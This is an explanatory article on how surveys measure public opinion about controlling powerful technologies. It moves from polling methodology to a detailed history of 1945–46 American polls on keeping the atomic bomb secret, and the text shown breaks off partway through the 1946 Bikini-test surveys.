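# Public opinion on controlling powerful technologies, from the atomic bomb to artificial intelligence

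## What surveys can show about views on controlling a technology

Public opinion on powerful technologies means the views of ordinary people, rather than officials and specialists, on inventions that could do great good or great harm. Pollsters have collected these views since August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They have since asked about nuclear power, genetic engineering, deliberate cooling of the climate and artificial intelligence. They often ask who should hold the technology, whether to share its secrets, and whether to place it under international control, meaning rules or an agency that bind several states. Most people who answer know little about the technology, which makes their answers harder to interpret than, for example, answers about how they plan to vote.

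Suppose a polling firm calls a bus driver and asks, "Do you favor or oppose putting gene drives under the control of an international agency?" A gene drive is a genetic change that scientists design to spread through a wild population as it breeds. The driver has heard the term once, in a radio item about mosquitoes. She says "favor", and the firm counts her among the 60 percent who back international control.

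### Four things inside one answer

Her one word could rest on several different things, and a longer interview might have pulled them apart:

| What the question measures | Invented question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| View of the technology | "Will gene drives do more good than harm?" | More good |
| Belief about how it works | "Do the animals that scientists release pass the change on to their offspring?" | No (she is wrong) |
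| Preferred policy | "Should a country need its neighbors' consent before it releases one?" | Yes |
| Trust in whoever would carry it out | "Would you trust a United Nations agency to decide?" | No |

She likes the technology, misunderstands it, wants rules for it, and distrusts the United Nations, the most obvious body to enforce them. If the firm had named the United Nations in its original question, she might well have said "oppose". The firm could test whether her factual mistake matters by telling her that the change passes to offspring and asking about consent again. If she gives the same answer, her policy view never depended on the mistake.

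In *The Politics of Failure*, the political scientist Graham (1989) reviewed more than 500 American surveys from 1938 to 1988, many of them on nuclear weapons and arms control, and tracked awareness, knowledge, interest and opinion separately. He found that awareness of nuclear issues was extremely high but detailed knowledge was extremely low. A survey showing that a large share of people have heard of a weapon or a treaty is therefore poor evidence that they could describe it.

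### Answers from people who have no view

Some people who answer a survey question had no view on the subject before they were asked, and make up an answer on the spot. Researchers call such an answer a nonattitude.

The clearest way to detect nonattitudes is to ask about something that does not exist. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their opinion of various organizations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Six of the organizations were invented, including a "World Space Agency" and a "German Nuclear Forum". A random half of the sample saw a "don't know" button. The other half could only skip the question, and were not told that they could. The share who gave an opinion of the World Space Agency was 59 percent without the button and 21 percent with it. For the German Nuclear Forum, the share fell from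 66 percent to 24 percent.

Philip Converse, the political scientist who gave the problem its classic form in 1964, thought these people were in effect flipping a mental coin. Sturgis and Smith (2010) disagreed in *Fictitious issues revisited*, because the Britons they surveyed seemed to guess what a non-existent policy was about and then answer according to their party loyalties. The German results fit neither account neatly. The organization's name mattered a lot. Without the button, 86 percent judged an invented "Environmental Court", but only 40 percent judged a "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name gives no clue to its work. But people answered in about three seconds on average, and quicker answers were more likely to contain an opinion, which suggests that people were reacting hastily to a familiar word. So when 59 percent have a view on a World Space Agency, the figure may contain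 some information about how people feel about space or world agencies, but it contains none about the agency itself.

Leaving out people who answer "don't know" can also turn a minority into a majority. If 40 people in 100 favor a treaty, 30 oppose it and 30 don't know, a newspaper can truthfully report either that 40 percent favor the treaty or that 57 percent of those with an opinion do. The practice goes back at least to 1947, when the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), then at the University of Denver, left out the undecided when it compared four countries' views on government ownership of industry in *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries*.

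### Stable totals, changing people

Converse arrived at his coin-flip idea because he had interviewed the same people more than once. The totals for and against hardly moved between interviews, while individuals moved a great deal. It is easy to see how both can happen. Take 100 people who answer a question on international control in March and again in June:

| | Support in June | Oppose in June | March total |
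|---|---|---|---|
| Support in March | 40 | 20 | **60** |
| Oppose in March | 20 | 20 | **40** |
| June total | **60** | **40** | **100** |

Support is 60 percent in both surveys. This is *aggregate stability*, which means that the share of a population holding a view stays about the same from one survey to the next. *Individual stability* means that the same person gives the same answer when asked again. Here only 60 out of 100 people did so, because twenty supporters changed their answer and twenty other people became supporters.

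Sixty matching answers out of 100 is not far above what chance could produce. If all 100 people had answered at random both times, with a 60 percent chance of saying "support", about 52 would have given the same answer twice (36 supporting and 16 opposing). So the table could describe a public made up mostly of guessers, or one in which 40 people thought hard and changed their minds.

A third interview, in September, would help to decide. Guessers have no memory of their earlier answer, so if a fixed group of guessers does all the switching, March and September should match about as often as March and June did, for 60 people in 100. Real conversions accumulate. If people kept changing their minds at the rate in the table, only about 53 would give the same answer in September as in March. (A sample of 100 is far too small to tell 60 from 53, but several thousand people would do.)

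### What each survey design can establish

Most of the long records of opinion on technology come from repeated cross-sections, which put the same question to a new sample at each date. This design would have produced only the totals in that table, 60 and 60. It can show whether the total rose, fell or stayed the same, but not which people changed their answers. It can link a change to an event only by timing, which is weak evidence when several things happened in the same month. It also depends on the question staying the same. In 1947, NORC was already warning readers to be careful when comparing polls whose wording and dates differed.

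A panel study questions the same people more than once, so it can show how many of them moved from each answer to another. Repeated interviews also cause problems. People drop out, and those who stay may not resemble those who leave. Taking part can also change people, as when someone who has been interviewed three times about gene drives starts reading about them.

To find out whether a particular fact, argument or phrase changes people's views, researchers use a split-ballot experiment, in which random parts of the sample get different versions of a question or text. Andersen and colleagues did this with their "don't know" button. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a gap bigger than chance would produce must come from the version. Researchers could test whether correcting the bus driver's mistake changes opinions by telling a random half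 of the sample how gene drives spread, telling the other half nothing, and comparing their policy answers. The experiment can't establish whether the effect would last a week, or whether it would survive a real debate in which people also hear opposing arguments.

Policies usually combine several features, and a conjoint experiment can measure how each one affects people's choices. Each person chooses between two proposals whose features vary at random. One treaty might have foreign inspectors, ten member states and trade penalties, while the other has no inspectors, fifty members and no penalties. Suppose that over thousands of such choices, people pick the treaty with inspectors 58 percent of the time when the other treaty has none. Inspectors then make a proposal more popular, on average across the other features it might have. This doesn't mean that 58 percent of people want a treaty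 with inspectors, because respondents had to choose one of the two, and some would have preferred no treaty at all.

### How big a change has to be

Even a perfectly run poll will wobble, because it reaches only some of the people. The margin of sampling error describes how much. The usual formula, which ABC News publishes in its polling standards, gives the margin at the 95 percent level for a sample of *n* people:

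margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which assumes an evenly divided public, the case with the largest margin of error. For 1,000 people, 0.25 / 1,000 is 0.00025, its square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If a poll finds 60 percent support, the true figure probably lies between 57 and 63 percent. The margin is smaller when opinion is lopsided, at about 2 points for 1,000 people split 90–10 (Langer, 2008, *Sampling Error*).

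A *change* between two polls has a larger margin than either poll alone, because both of them wobble. The two variances add up:

margin on the change = 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000 + 0.25 / 1,000) = 4.4 points

So a fall from 60 to 57 percent between two polls of 1,000 may be nothing, and a fall from 60 to 54 probably reflects something. Subgroups need much bigger shifts:

| People in each sample | Margin for one poll | Margin on a change between two polls |
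|---|---|---|
| 200 (a typical subgroup) | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |

These margins of error are minimums. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily to make up for people who are hard to reach, and this weighting widens the margin. Langer Research, a polling firm, warns that many published polls leave this out. Headlines about "net support" (supporters minus opponents) are even less reliable. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives an example in which a lead grows from 5 points to 8 between two polls, but the margin of error on that 3-point change is plus or minus 8 points.

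The 95 percent level also means that when opinion has not changed, about one comparison in twenty will still appear to show a shift by chance. A series of polls moving in the same direction is better evidence of change than any single pair, even if each step is too small to count alone. Robert Shapiro and Benjamin Page examined 1,128 American survey questions that pollsters had repeated word for word between 1935 and 1982. Their threshold for a change was 6 points, somewhat above the 4.4 in the table. Graham reports that half of the questions on foreign policy and defense showed no change by that standard. This evidence concerns aggregate stability and does not show how many individuals changed their views in ways that offset one another.

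### Why 1940s quotas and online panels need more caution

This arithmetic assumes that the sample was drawn at random and that everyone had a known chance of selection. The first polls on the atomic bomb did not meet these conditions. American pollsters of the 1940s mostly used quota samples, in which the office told each interviewer how many people to find in each group, such as men or women, and the interviewer chose whom to approach.

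The samples were unrepresentative, partly by design. George Gallup wanted to predict elections, so he sampled groups in proportion to their usual share of the vote. Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, in *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, compared a December 1940 Gallup poll with the census. Women made up 33 percent of the sample but 50 percent of adults. The corresponding figures were 3 and 9 percent for African Americans, and 12 and 25 percent for Southerners. Interviewers had no quota for education and tended to choose approachable people in safe neighborhoods, so almost 30 percent of a typical sample had been to college, compared with about 11 percent of the population.

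A rise or fall between two similar 1940s polls is more trustworthy than the exact level in either. When Berinsky and colleagues reweighted the data to match the census, Democratic Party identification rose by 4 points on average, because the missing Southerners were mostly Democrats. Support for compulsory military service barely changed, because the polls had too few Southerners, who tended to be hawkish, and too few women, who tended to be dovish. On both questions, the corrected and uncorrected lines rose and fell together. But the errors on military service offset each other by luck, and they might not do so on a question about sharing scientific secrets, where education might matter a good deal.

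Today's cheapest surveys, opt-in online panels, have a related problem because they recruit volunteers through advertisements, reward sites and email lists. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited at random by mail, using the same questionnaire in 2021 with about 5,000 people in each. It checked 28 answers against official statistics and similar benchmarks. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the random ones by 2.6. The margin-of-error formula gives 1.4 points for 5,000 people, so even the better panels missed by more than sampling error would explain.

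Much of the error in opt-in polls seems to come from people who click through for the reward and say "yes" to nearly everything. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that removing these people generally helps, but no single method removes them reliably.

Such respondents can make a trend appear where there is none. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, reported that 12 percent of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8 percent in 2018, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. The two online polls had 19,101 and 13,146 respondents, according to Lamb's *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits*. With samples that large, the formula gives a margin of about 1.1 points on the change, so a 4-point rise looks certain. But YouGov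 rechecked its data and conceded, in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, that fraudulent respondents had shifted the key result by a few points, and the charity withdrew the report. Larger samples don't prevent this problem, because they reduce only the kind of error that the formula measures.

### Wording, agreement, salience and sponsors

A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is phrased rather than by a difference in views. Suppose a random half of a sample of 1,000 is asked, "Should an international agency control gene drives?" and 58 percent say yes. The other half is asked, "Should our country give up control of its gene drives to an international agency?" and 41 percent say yes. The margin of error on a gap between two groups of 500 is about 6 points, so chance won't explain the 17-point gap. The second question mentions a loss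 of national control that the first leaves out. Neither wording is the "true" one, because a real treaty would involve both the agency and the loss, and opponents would make sure that everyone heard about the loss. Question order can have a similar effect. Asking about terrorists first, for example, will probably raise support for strict control.

Agreement bias is the tendency to say "agree" or "yes" regardless of the question. A survey might find that 60 percent of one half of its sample agree that "only our own government should hold this technology", while 58 percent of the other half agree that "several governments should hold it jointly". These figures add up to 118 percent, so, since the halves are alike, at least about 18 percent of the public would agree with whichever statement they heard. Asking people to choose between the two statements removes most of the problem. The same bias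 may explain an old result in which about two-thirds of the Americans who gave an opinion on a fictitious "Agricultural Trade Act" supported it.

None of this shows how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which is called its salience. If 70 percent of people favor a gene-drive treaty but only 1 percent would think of it when voting, a politician can safely ignore the 70 percent. *Public issues or issue publics* (2021) supports the broader point with voting data showing that how much a policy view affects someone's vote depends on how important that person finds the issue. Importance explains more of the variation than political sophistication does. Pollsters often measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Graham objects to treating swings in the answers as changes of opinion. A person can stop worrying about nuclear war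 for a year without changing their view on arms control.

A poll's sponsor can influence its result without falsifying any numbers. A company that makes gene drives might ask, "Should the law let scientists use gene drives to stop malaria, after safety checks?" A group that campaigns against them might ask, "Should the law let companies release genetic changes that nobody can recall?" Each would get the majority it hoped for. A sponsor can also ask ten questions and publish only the three with the most favorable answers. The remedy is to read the full questionnaire, including whatever came before the question in the headline.

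Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found probable chatbot answers in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies, and in around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys, funded the study and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had warned that chatbots could overrun such surveys, declined to take part, citing Prolific's financial stake and the fact that outsiders could not test the tool. The study may still be right, but its funding is a reason for independent researchers to test the tool.

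Some polls are fabricated, which is a different problem from slanted questions. In October 2026 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, condemned the fabrication of polling data after another organization admitted to producing fake polls (AAPOR, 2026).

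## Keeping the atomic secret, 1945 to 1946

One of the first questions American pollsters asked about the atomic bomb was whether the country should keep the secret of how to make it. The government was already using the term. On August 9, 1945, President Harry Truman said on the radio that the United States and Britain, "who have the secret of its production", would not reveal it until there was a way to control the bomb. Many of the physicists who had worked on the bomb disliked talk of a secret because they thought it misled people about what other countries lacked.

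### What other countries lacked

Scientists had already published the physics before the war. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

The United States had learned to make the explosive material for a bomb on an industrial scale in two ways, and it kept the engineering of both secret. The first was to separate uranium-235, the form that works in a bomb, from natural uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and is about 1 percent heavier, so a factory has to sort the atoms by that small difference in weight. The second was to turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium in a reactor. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium from fuel so radioactive that workers must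 handle it by remote control.

Another country would also need factories and uranium ore, neither of which spies could steal. Building the factories had taken most of the project's $2 billion, and the United States and Britain were trying to buy up the ore.

In a statement on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, reproduced in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*, Truman said that American scientists normally published their work, but that for now the government would not divulge the technical processes of production. But six days later the government published the Smyth Report, an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime program that built the bomb), had commissioned it. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and explained the basic physics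 of the weapon.

A group of project scientists in Chicago thought that more had been given away than the public realized. In a statement quoted by Time magazine in October 1945, they said that the greatest secret had been that a bomb was possible at all. The Smyth Report had then shown which methods could produce one, and a trained staff could follow any of them step by step. A retrospective from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise calls Hiroshima itself "the great disclosure". After August 6, a government considering spending billions on a bomb no longer had to worry that such a weapon wouldn't work. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, some project scientists had argued against using the bomb partly because other countries might assume that the American effort had failed if it went unused.

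When scientists said that there was no secret, they meant that no single fact or drawing kept another industrial country from building a bomb. They overstated this a little, since the Smyth Report left out the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave that design to Soviet intelligence in 1945. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

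### Groves's twenty years and the scientists' five

Groves expected the American monopoly to last for as long as twenty years, mostly because he believed that the Soviet Union had little good uranium of its own and that its factories could not produce equipment of the necessary precision. But the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who all knew the project well, thought that the Soviet Union could obtain high-grade ore and build a bomb fairly quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the early attempts to regulate atomic energy, write that the project's secrecy rules stifled this disagreement in late 1944 and early 1945.

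The scientists who spoke in public gave much shorter estimates. The Chicago group said two to five years, and participants at a conference in Denver in December 1945 said three to five, however much the United States kept secret. They argued that the United States had needed about three years to get from the laboratory to the battlefield, and that anyone who followed would have less to find out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It had found much of its early uranium in Germany and Czechoslovakia.

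Few people could check Groves's figure, because he controlled the information needed for a rival estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a historian who judged that the public gave his predictions more weight than anyone else's because people assumed he knew the most secrets. They also identify Groves as the source of Truman's belief, in early 1946, that the monopoly would last a long time.

Secrecy also hurt the side that kept it. Leviero, in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, reported Szilard's testimony to a Senate committee on December 10, 1945. Szilard said that the army had set the bomb back eighteen months by forbidding scientists on different parts of the project to compare notes. British scientists, who were free to talk to one another, had realized by 1941 that enough light uranium could be made for a bomb, and the Americans learned this from them. The eighteen months was Szilard's best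 guess, and he was a critic of Groves's methods.

### Most people wanted to keep the secret and expected to lose it

Gallup asked Americans whether the United States should keep the secret of the atomic bomb to itself or put it under the control of the new United Nations Security Council. Jackson (1946) compiled the results in *The Quarter's Polls*, in the winter 1945–46 issue of *Public Opinion Quarterly*. In September 1945, 73 percent wanted to keep the secret and 14 percent favored United Nations control. In October, 71 percent wanted to keep it, 17 percent favored United Nations control, and 12 percent had no opinion.

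Gallup also asked in October whether the United States *could* keep the secret, or whether other nations would develop atomic bombs. Only 22 percent thought the country could keep it, while 65 percent expected other nations to develop bombs and 13 percent had no opinion.

Many people must have both wanted to keep the secret and expected others to develop the bomb, which looks like an odd pair of answers. Out of every 100 people, 71 gave the first answer and 65 gave the second. That makes 136 answers from 100 people, so at least 36 of them gave both. The true figure could be as high as 65, and it would be about 46 if the two answers were unrelated.

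The floor of 36 percent holds only if the same people answered both questions. Gallup often gave each half of its sample a different version of the questionnaire, so two results from one month could come from different people. Graham's appendix lists both questions under survey number 357K. The letter marks the version, so the same half-sample answered both, and the floor holds, give or take a few points of sampling error.

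The same figures show that most of the support for secrecy did not depend on the mistaken belief that the monopoly could last. Even if all of the 22 percent who thought the secret would last were among the 71 percent who wanted to keep it, they would be less than a third of that group. If the Chicago scientists had explained the Smyth Report to them and converted every one to United Nations control, keeping the secret would still have won, by 49 percent to 39.

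Graham's appendix also records the other half of the October sample, who got a slightly different question, as well as surveys from before and after:

| Gallup survey | Who would keep the secret | United Nations control | Keep it | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | United States and England | 19% | 73% | 8% |
| October 1945, half the sample | United States | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| October 1945, other half | United States and England | 24% | 64% | 12% |
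| April 1946 | United States | 25% | 68% | 7% |
| October 1946 | United States | 18% | 75% | 7% |

Support for secrecy was 7 points lower when the question included England. If each half of the sample had about 1,500 people, as Gallup's halves did in 1944, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 3.6 points for that gap, so the wording probably had a real effect. The reason is unclear, but people who heard that two countries would hold the secret may have found it less strange to share it with others.

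The published September figures probably come from the August survey, because Jackson gives release dates and Graham lists no Gallup survey on the secret in September. If so, the two records give different figures for support for United Nations control (14 and 19 percent), and the apparent rise to 17 percent in October is not evidence that support grew.

NORC found the same broad result as Gallup. In October 1945 it asked whether to share the secret with "the other United Nations", which could still mean the wartime allies, and 72 percent preferred to keep it. Graham reports that a majority still opposed sharing it even when interviewers added that the United Nations could stop any country from using the bomb to start a war.

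He says it is hard to overstate how intensely people felt about keeping the secret. But when Gallup asked that October what the most important problem of the coming year would be, 42 percent said jobs, 32 percent said strikes and labor troubles, and 2 percent said controlling the atomic bomb. People may have had firm views on the secret when an interviewer raised it but thought about it very little otherwise.

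### Guesses about when, and who

*Fortune* magazine asked a more precise question, which Jackson dates to the end of November. It reminded people that the United States had taken about five years to develop the bomb, and asked how long another country would need without any American help:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Less than five years | 52.7% |
| About five years | 12.9% |
| More than five years | 11.7% |
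| Never | 4.5% |
| Don't know | 18.2% |

About 66 percent expected another country to have the bomb within roughly five years, and they were right. Graham gives the public credit for this and contrasts it with the many experts who were wrong. Some of the credit is probably undeserved, because the five-year figure came from the question and people could naturally suppose that a second country would be a bit quicker than the first. When *Fortune* asked which nation or nations would probably be first, 40 percent said Russia, but 29 percent said Germany and 7 percent Japan, both under Allied occupation. By October 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, about 60 percent thought that Russia was making atomic bombs in quantity, nearly two years before it had tested one. People who always expect the bomb to spread quickly will be right when it does, so a correct forecast is weaker evidence of understanding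 than it seems.

Only 4.5 percent told *Fortune* that no other country would ever develop the bomb, while 22 percent told Gallup that the United States could keep the secret. The two results are compatible because Gallup's question gave no time limit, so someone who expected a fifteen-year monopoly might well have said that the country could keep its secret. *Fortune* also discouraged the answer "never" by asking "about how long".

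Canadians also had a stake in the secret, because their country had worked on the bomb with the United States and Britain. In December 1945 the Canadian Institute of Public Opinion asked whether the three countries should tell Russia that they were ready to join a world government and give it all the secrets of the bomb, or go on trying to keep the details secret. Respondents favored secrecy by 58 percent to 32.

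The Canadian and American questions differ too much to establish that Canadians were about twice as willing as Americans to share the secret. The alternative to secrecy in the Canadian question was a world government that Russia might join, while in Gallup's it was a Security Council that already existed on paper. A Canadian who said "keep secret" might have been objecting to the world government.

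The difference between income groups within Canada is more reliable, because everyone there was asked the same question. Among Canadians with high incomes, 48 percent wanted secrecy and 45 percent wanted to share, compared with 64 percent and 26 percent among those with low incomes. In the United States, Graham finds only slight differences between social groups on questions about international control.

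### Why some histories say 90 percent

Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the atomic secret, while 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. Both figures come from Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, a standard history of the period. The first figure fits Gallup's results well, but the second is 25 points above Gallup's 65 percent. Leaving out people with no opinion would raise Gallup's figure only to 75 percent.

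The most likely source is NORC, which asked in September whether other countries would "be able to find out by themselves" how to make atomic bombs. According to Graham's appendix, 81 percent said they would, rising to 85 percent in February 1946. NORC's question is easier to say yes to than Gallup's, because a country can find out how to make a bomb and never build one. If a tenth of NORC's September sample had no opinion, the 81 percent who said yes made up 90 percent of those who had one, which would match Herken's figure exactly, though he or his source may have just rounded up.

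If one sample had split 70 to 30 against sharing the secret and 90 to 10 in expecting others to discover it, at least 60 percent would have held both majority views. In Gallup's data, the minimum is 36 percent. Either figure would mean that many people held both views, but only the higher one would make it certain that most did.

NORC also ran a split-ballot experiment on the question. It first told a random half of the sample that most scientists agreed that other countries would work out how to make the bomb within ten years. Graham reports that the share who expected the bomb to spread was only 5 points higher in this half, and he takes this as a sign that expert testimony made little difference. But 81 percent of the other half already expected the bomb to spread, so the statement could have persuaded at most 19 percent of people, and it persuaded roughly a quarter of them.

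### Whether the two views conflict

A person could consistently hold both majority views, although Zaidi and Dafoe describe them as "in tension with one another". Suppose a rival would need five years to build a bomb alone, but two with American engineering methods. Keeping the methods secret would then delay the rival by three years. Someone who thought the delay worthwhile could want to keep the secret while fully expecting to lose it.

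Other polls from the same months suggest that many people did not expect to be safe forever. In a NORC poll from December 1945, 59 percent saw a "very real danger" that somebody would use an atomic bomb against the United States in the next 25 years, which could happen only if the United States lost its monopoly. Gallup found that 47 percent thought the discovery of the bomb made another world war less likely, while only 18 percent thought it made one more likely. A person with both opinions had a reason to want the American lead to last as long as possible, but the pollsters did not ask for reasons, so the results don't show whether anyone reasoned this way. Interviewers asked people about this directly in the summer of 1946.

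Whether secrecy was wise depends on what the United States could do with the extra years. *Time* argued that American bargaining power would shrink with every month that passed without a binding agreement, so the lead was useful only if the government used it to negotiate. The columnist Walter Lippmann wanted to publish atomic information quickly and thoroughly, because it would then be easier to track what other nations were doing. Szilard doubted that a lead would help much in an arms race. He told the Senate committee that the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to move its people and factories out of the big cities, and that the Soviet Union could do the same in two or three years. Still, a rival with fewer engineering details would take longer, and even the scientists who wanted international control did not propose giving the Soviet Union the blueprints.

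A policy fails when it depends on the secret lasting. A government that expects to have twenty years can put off negotiations, refuse to compromise and neglect its defenses, then run out of time after four. Much of the public was more realistic than Groves about how long the secret would last. Secrecy even misled people inside the government. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a war plan of January 1946 that called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, to attack seventeen Soviet cities. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year, but nobody had told the planners how small the stockpile was.

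### How "sharing the secret" came to mean international control

In 1945, countries could have pursued international control by exchanging basic science, promising not to use the bomb, admitting inspectors, or handing their atomic factories to a common agency. Only some of these measures required the United States to tell anyone how to make a bomb. Newspapers and surveys, though, often reduced the issue to whether to share the secret.

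A cabinet meeting on September 21, 1945 did much to establish the phrase "the atomic secret". Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, wanted to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling the bomb and to exchange scientific information as part of an agreement. The cabinet was divided. Someone leaked the discussion, and the next morning's *New York Times* reported a plan to give the Soviet Union the atomic secret. It attributed the plan to Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, who had supported Stimson's approach and was well known for his friendly view of Moscow. Neither man had proposed giving away the bomb, but a reader of the newspaper would have thought that the cabinet was arguing about whether to hand over "the secret" and that those in favor were soft on Russia.

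Truman tried to correct this in a message to Congress on October 3. He wrote that the essential theoretical knowledge was already widely known and that foreign research could eventually catch up, and he proposed talks on international control. *Time* praised him for taking the discussion out of an "unreal context" in which the only choice was to share the secret with the Russians or keep it. Five days later, Truman revived the idea of a secret but limited it to know-how. He told reporters in Tennessee that the science was common knowledge, but that other countries would have to acquire the know-how by themselves, as the Americans had.

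This was a more accurate account of the situation than most people had heard, but the polls show no sign that it changed many minds. In October, Gallup still asked people to choose between giving "the secret" to the Security Council and keeping it, and they answered much as they had before. Neither option fit someone who wanted to publish the physics, keep the engineering secret and negotiate about the bombs, which was roughly Truman's position.

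Questions that left out the secret got very different answers. In October 1945, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, 67 percent wanted the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. That was four times the share who would let the Security Council control the secret. Such an agreement sounds as if it would require no sacrifice, so the 67 percent doesn't measure support for any serious plan. NORC asked a tougher question, whether the country should rely for its defense on making better atomic bombs than anyone else or on a world organization that would stop every country, including the United States, from using them. The world organization was preferred by 48 percent to 43.

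Graham thinks that the question of sharing the secret framed the entire debate and may have doomed public support for international control. His best evidence is a set of poll questions that tied the secret to something popular. In December 1945, NORC asked whether the United States should tell the world organization everything it knew about atomic bombs if Russia would admit inspectors only on that condition. Inspection was very popular, but respondents rejected this exchange. This shows that opponents could damage a proposal by describing it as sharing the secret. It is weaker evidence that they made the negotiations fail, since the negotiations had many other problems. Public opinion also helped the case for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe write that domestic pressure led Truman to commit to the principle in late 1945, before his Secretary of State had tried to get anything from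 Moscow in return.

In February 1946 news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic information. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents that exposed the ring, and the Canadian government had kept this secret for five months. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have leaked the story to the press, though they also mention the FBI and the Justice Department as possible sources. The stories helped supporters of a bill that would give the military a large role in atomic energy. They also frightened some scientists, who heard rumors that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge.

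Zaidi and Dafoe say that fears for the secret reduced public support for international cooperation, but Gallup's polls don't show a drop after the spy stories of February 1946. In October 1945, 71 percent wanted to keep the secret and 17 percent favored United Nations control, or 64 and 24 percent when the question mentioned England. In April 1946, the figures were 68 and 25 percent. The spy stories made the secret sound like an object that somebody could steal, so support for secrecy may have jumped in February and faded by April, when Gallup next asked. That same April, 42 percent of Americans told Gallup that some other country was already making atomic bombs, and people who believed that may have seen less point in guarding the secret.

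## The 1946 surveys before and after the Bikini bomb tests

Most early polls on the atomic secret recorded what people thought but not why. In the summer of 1946, a group of social scientists tried to find out both. A committee of the Social Science Research Council, an American body that organizes research across universities, had proposed the study early that year. The Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it through Cornell University. Eberhart (1947) summarized the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists from the bomb project.

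The researchers planned the study around two atomic bomb tests that the government had announced months ahead. In July 1946 the United States exploded the bombs at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, to test their effects on about ninety target ships. Interviewers questioned people in June and again in August so the researchers could compare opinion before and after the tests.

### Polls for the totals, long interviews for the reasons

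The psychologist Richard Crutchfield prepared the findings of the "extensive" surveys, which were ordinary polls. Angus Campbell, Sylvia Eberhart and Patricia Woodward prepared those of the "intensive" surveys, which used long interviews. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) presents both sets of findings in 310 pages. Eberhart and Leonard Cottrell, the sociologist who had chaired the sub-committee in charge of the study, turned the report into a short book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (1948).

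In a poll, the interviewer reads out a question and marks one of a few answers, which is quick enough to do with thousands of people. In a long interview, people answer in their own words and give their reasons, which the researchers later sort into groups. Suppose a farmer and a teacher both oppose United Nations control of the bomb. The farmer thinks that the United Nations is a foreign country, and the teacher thinks that Russia would cheat. A poll would count both only as opposed. Long interviews would also show that a simple correction might change the farmer's answer but not the teacher's. But they reach fewer people for the same money and depend more on the researchers' judgment in sorting the answers. Nearly all of the results in Eberhart's article come from the long interviews.

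### Nearly everyone had heard of the bomb

By August 1946, 98 percent of American adults had heard of the atomic bomb. Eberhart was struck that any event could reach so many people in a country where about one person in fourteen had no radio and read no newspaper or magazine. But a third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as vague as "to work for peace". The United Nations was supposed to take charge of the bomb, and the press and radio had covered it heavily for more than a year.

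Some of this third took part in politics. One in five respondents who said they had voted in the 1944 election did not know what the United Nations was.

Most of them could have found out, since about 85 percent of people had a working radio and almost as many read a daily newspaper. But fewer than four in ten said they listened to programs about world affairs, and even among people with a college education only six in ten did. Accounts of what the United Nations did reached mainly those who chose to listen, unlike the news of Hiroshima, which had reached even people who weren't interested.

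### A defense before anyone else had the bomb

Interviewers asked how long it would be before other countries could make the bomb. At least a quarter of people could not say. Only 2 percent said "never", and 5 percent said ten years or "a long time". Most of the rest expected it fairly soon, and many thought another country might already be making bombs. The scientists' forecasts had evidently reached a wide audience, as the polls of late 1945 also suggest.

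Expert opinion on defense had made much less impression. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, and many scientists had said there was no real defense against a surprise atomic attack by fast planes and rockets. Yet well over a third of the people interviewed thought the United States would work out a defense before other countries could make the bomb. A quarter said there was no defense, and a third would not give an opinion.

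According to Graham's record of the wording, interviewers asked whether a defense would come *before* other countries learned to make the bomb, so saying yes meant making a strong prediction. Someone who expected a foreign bomb in five years and an American defense in twenty would have had to say no.

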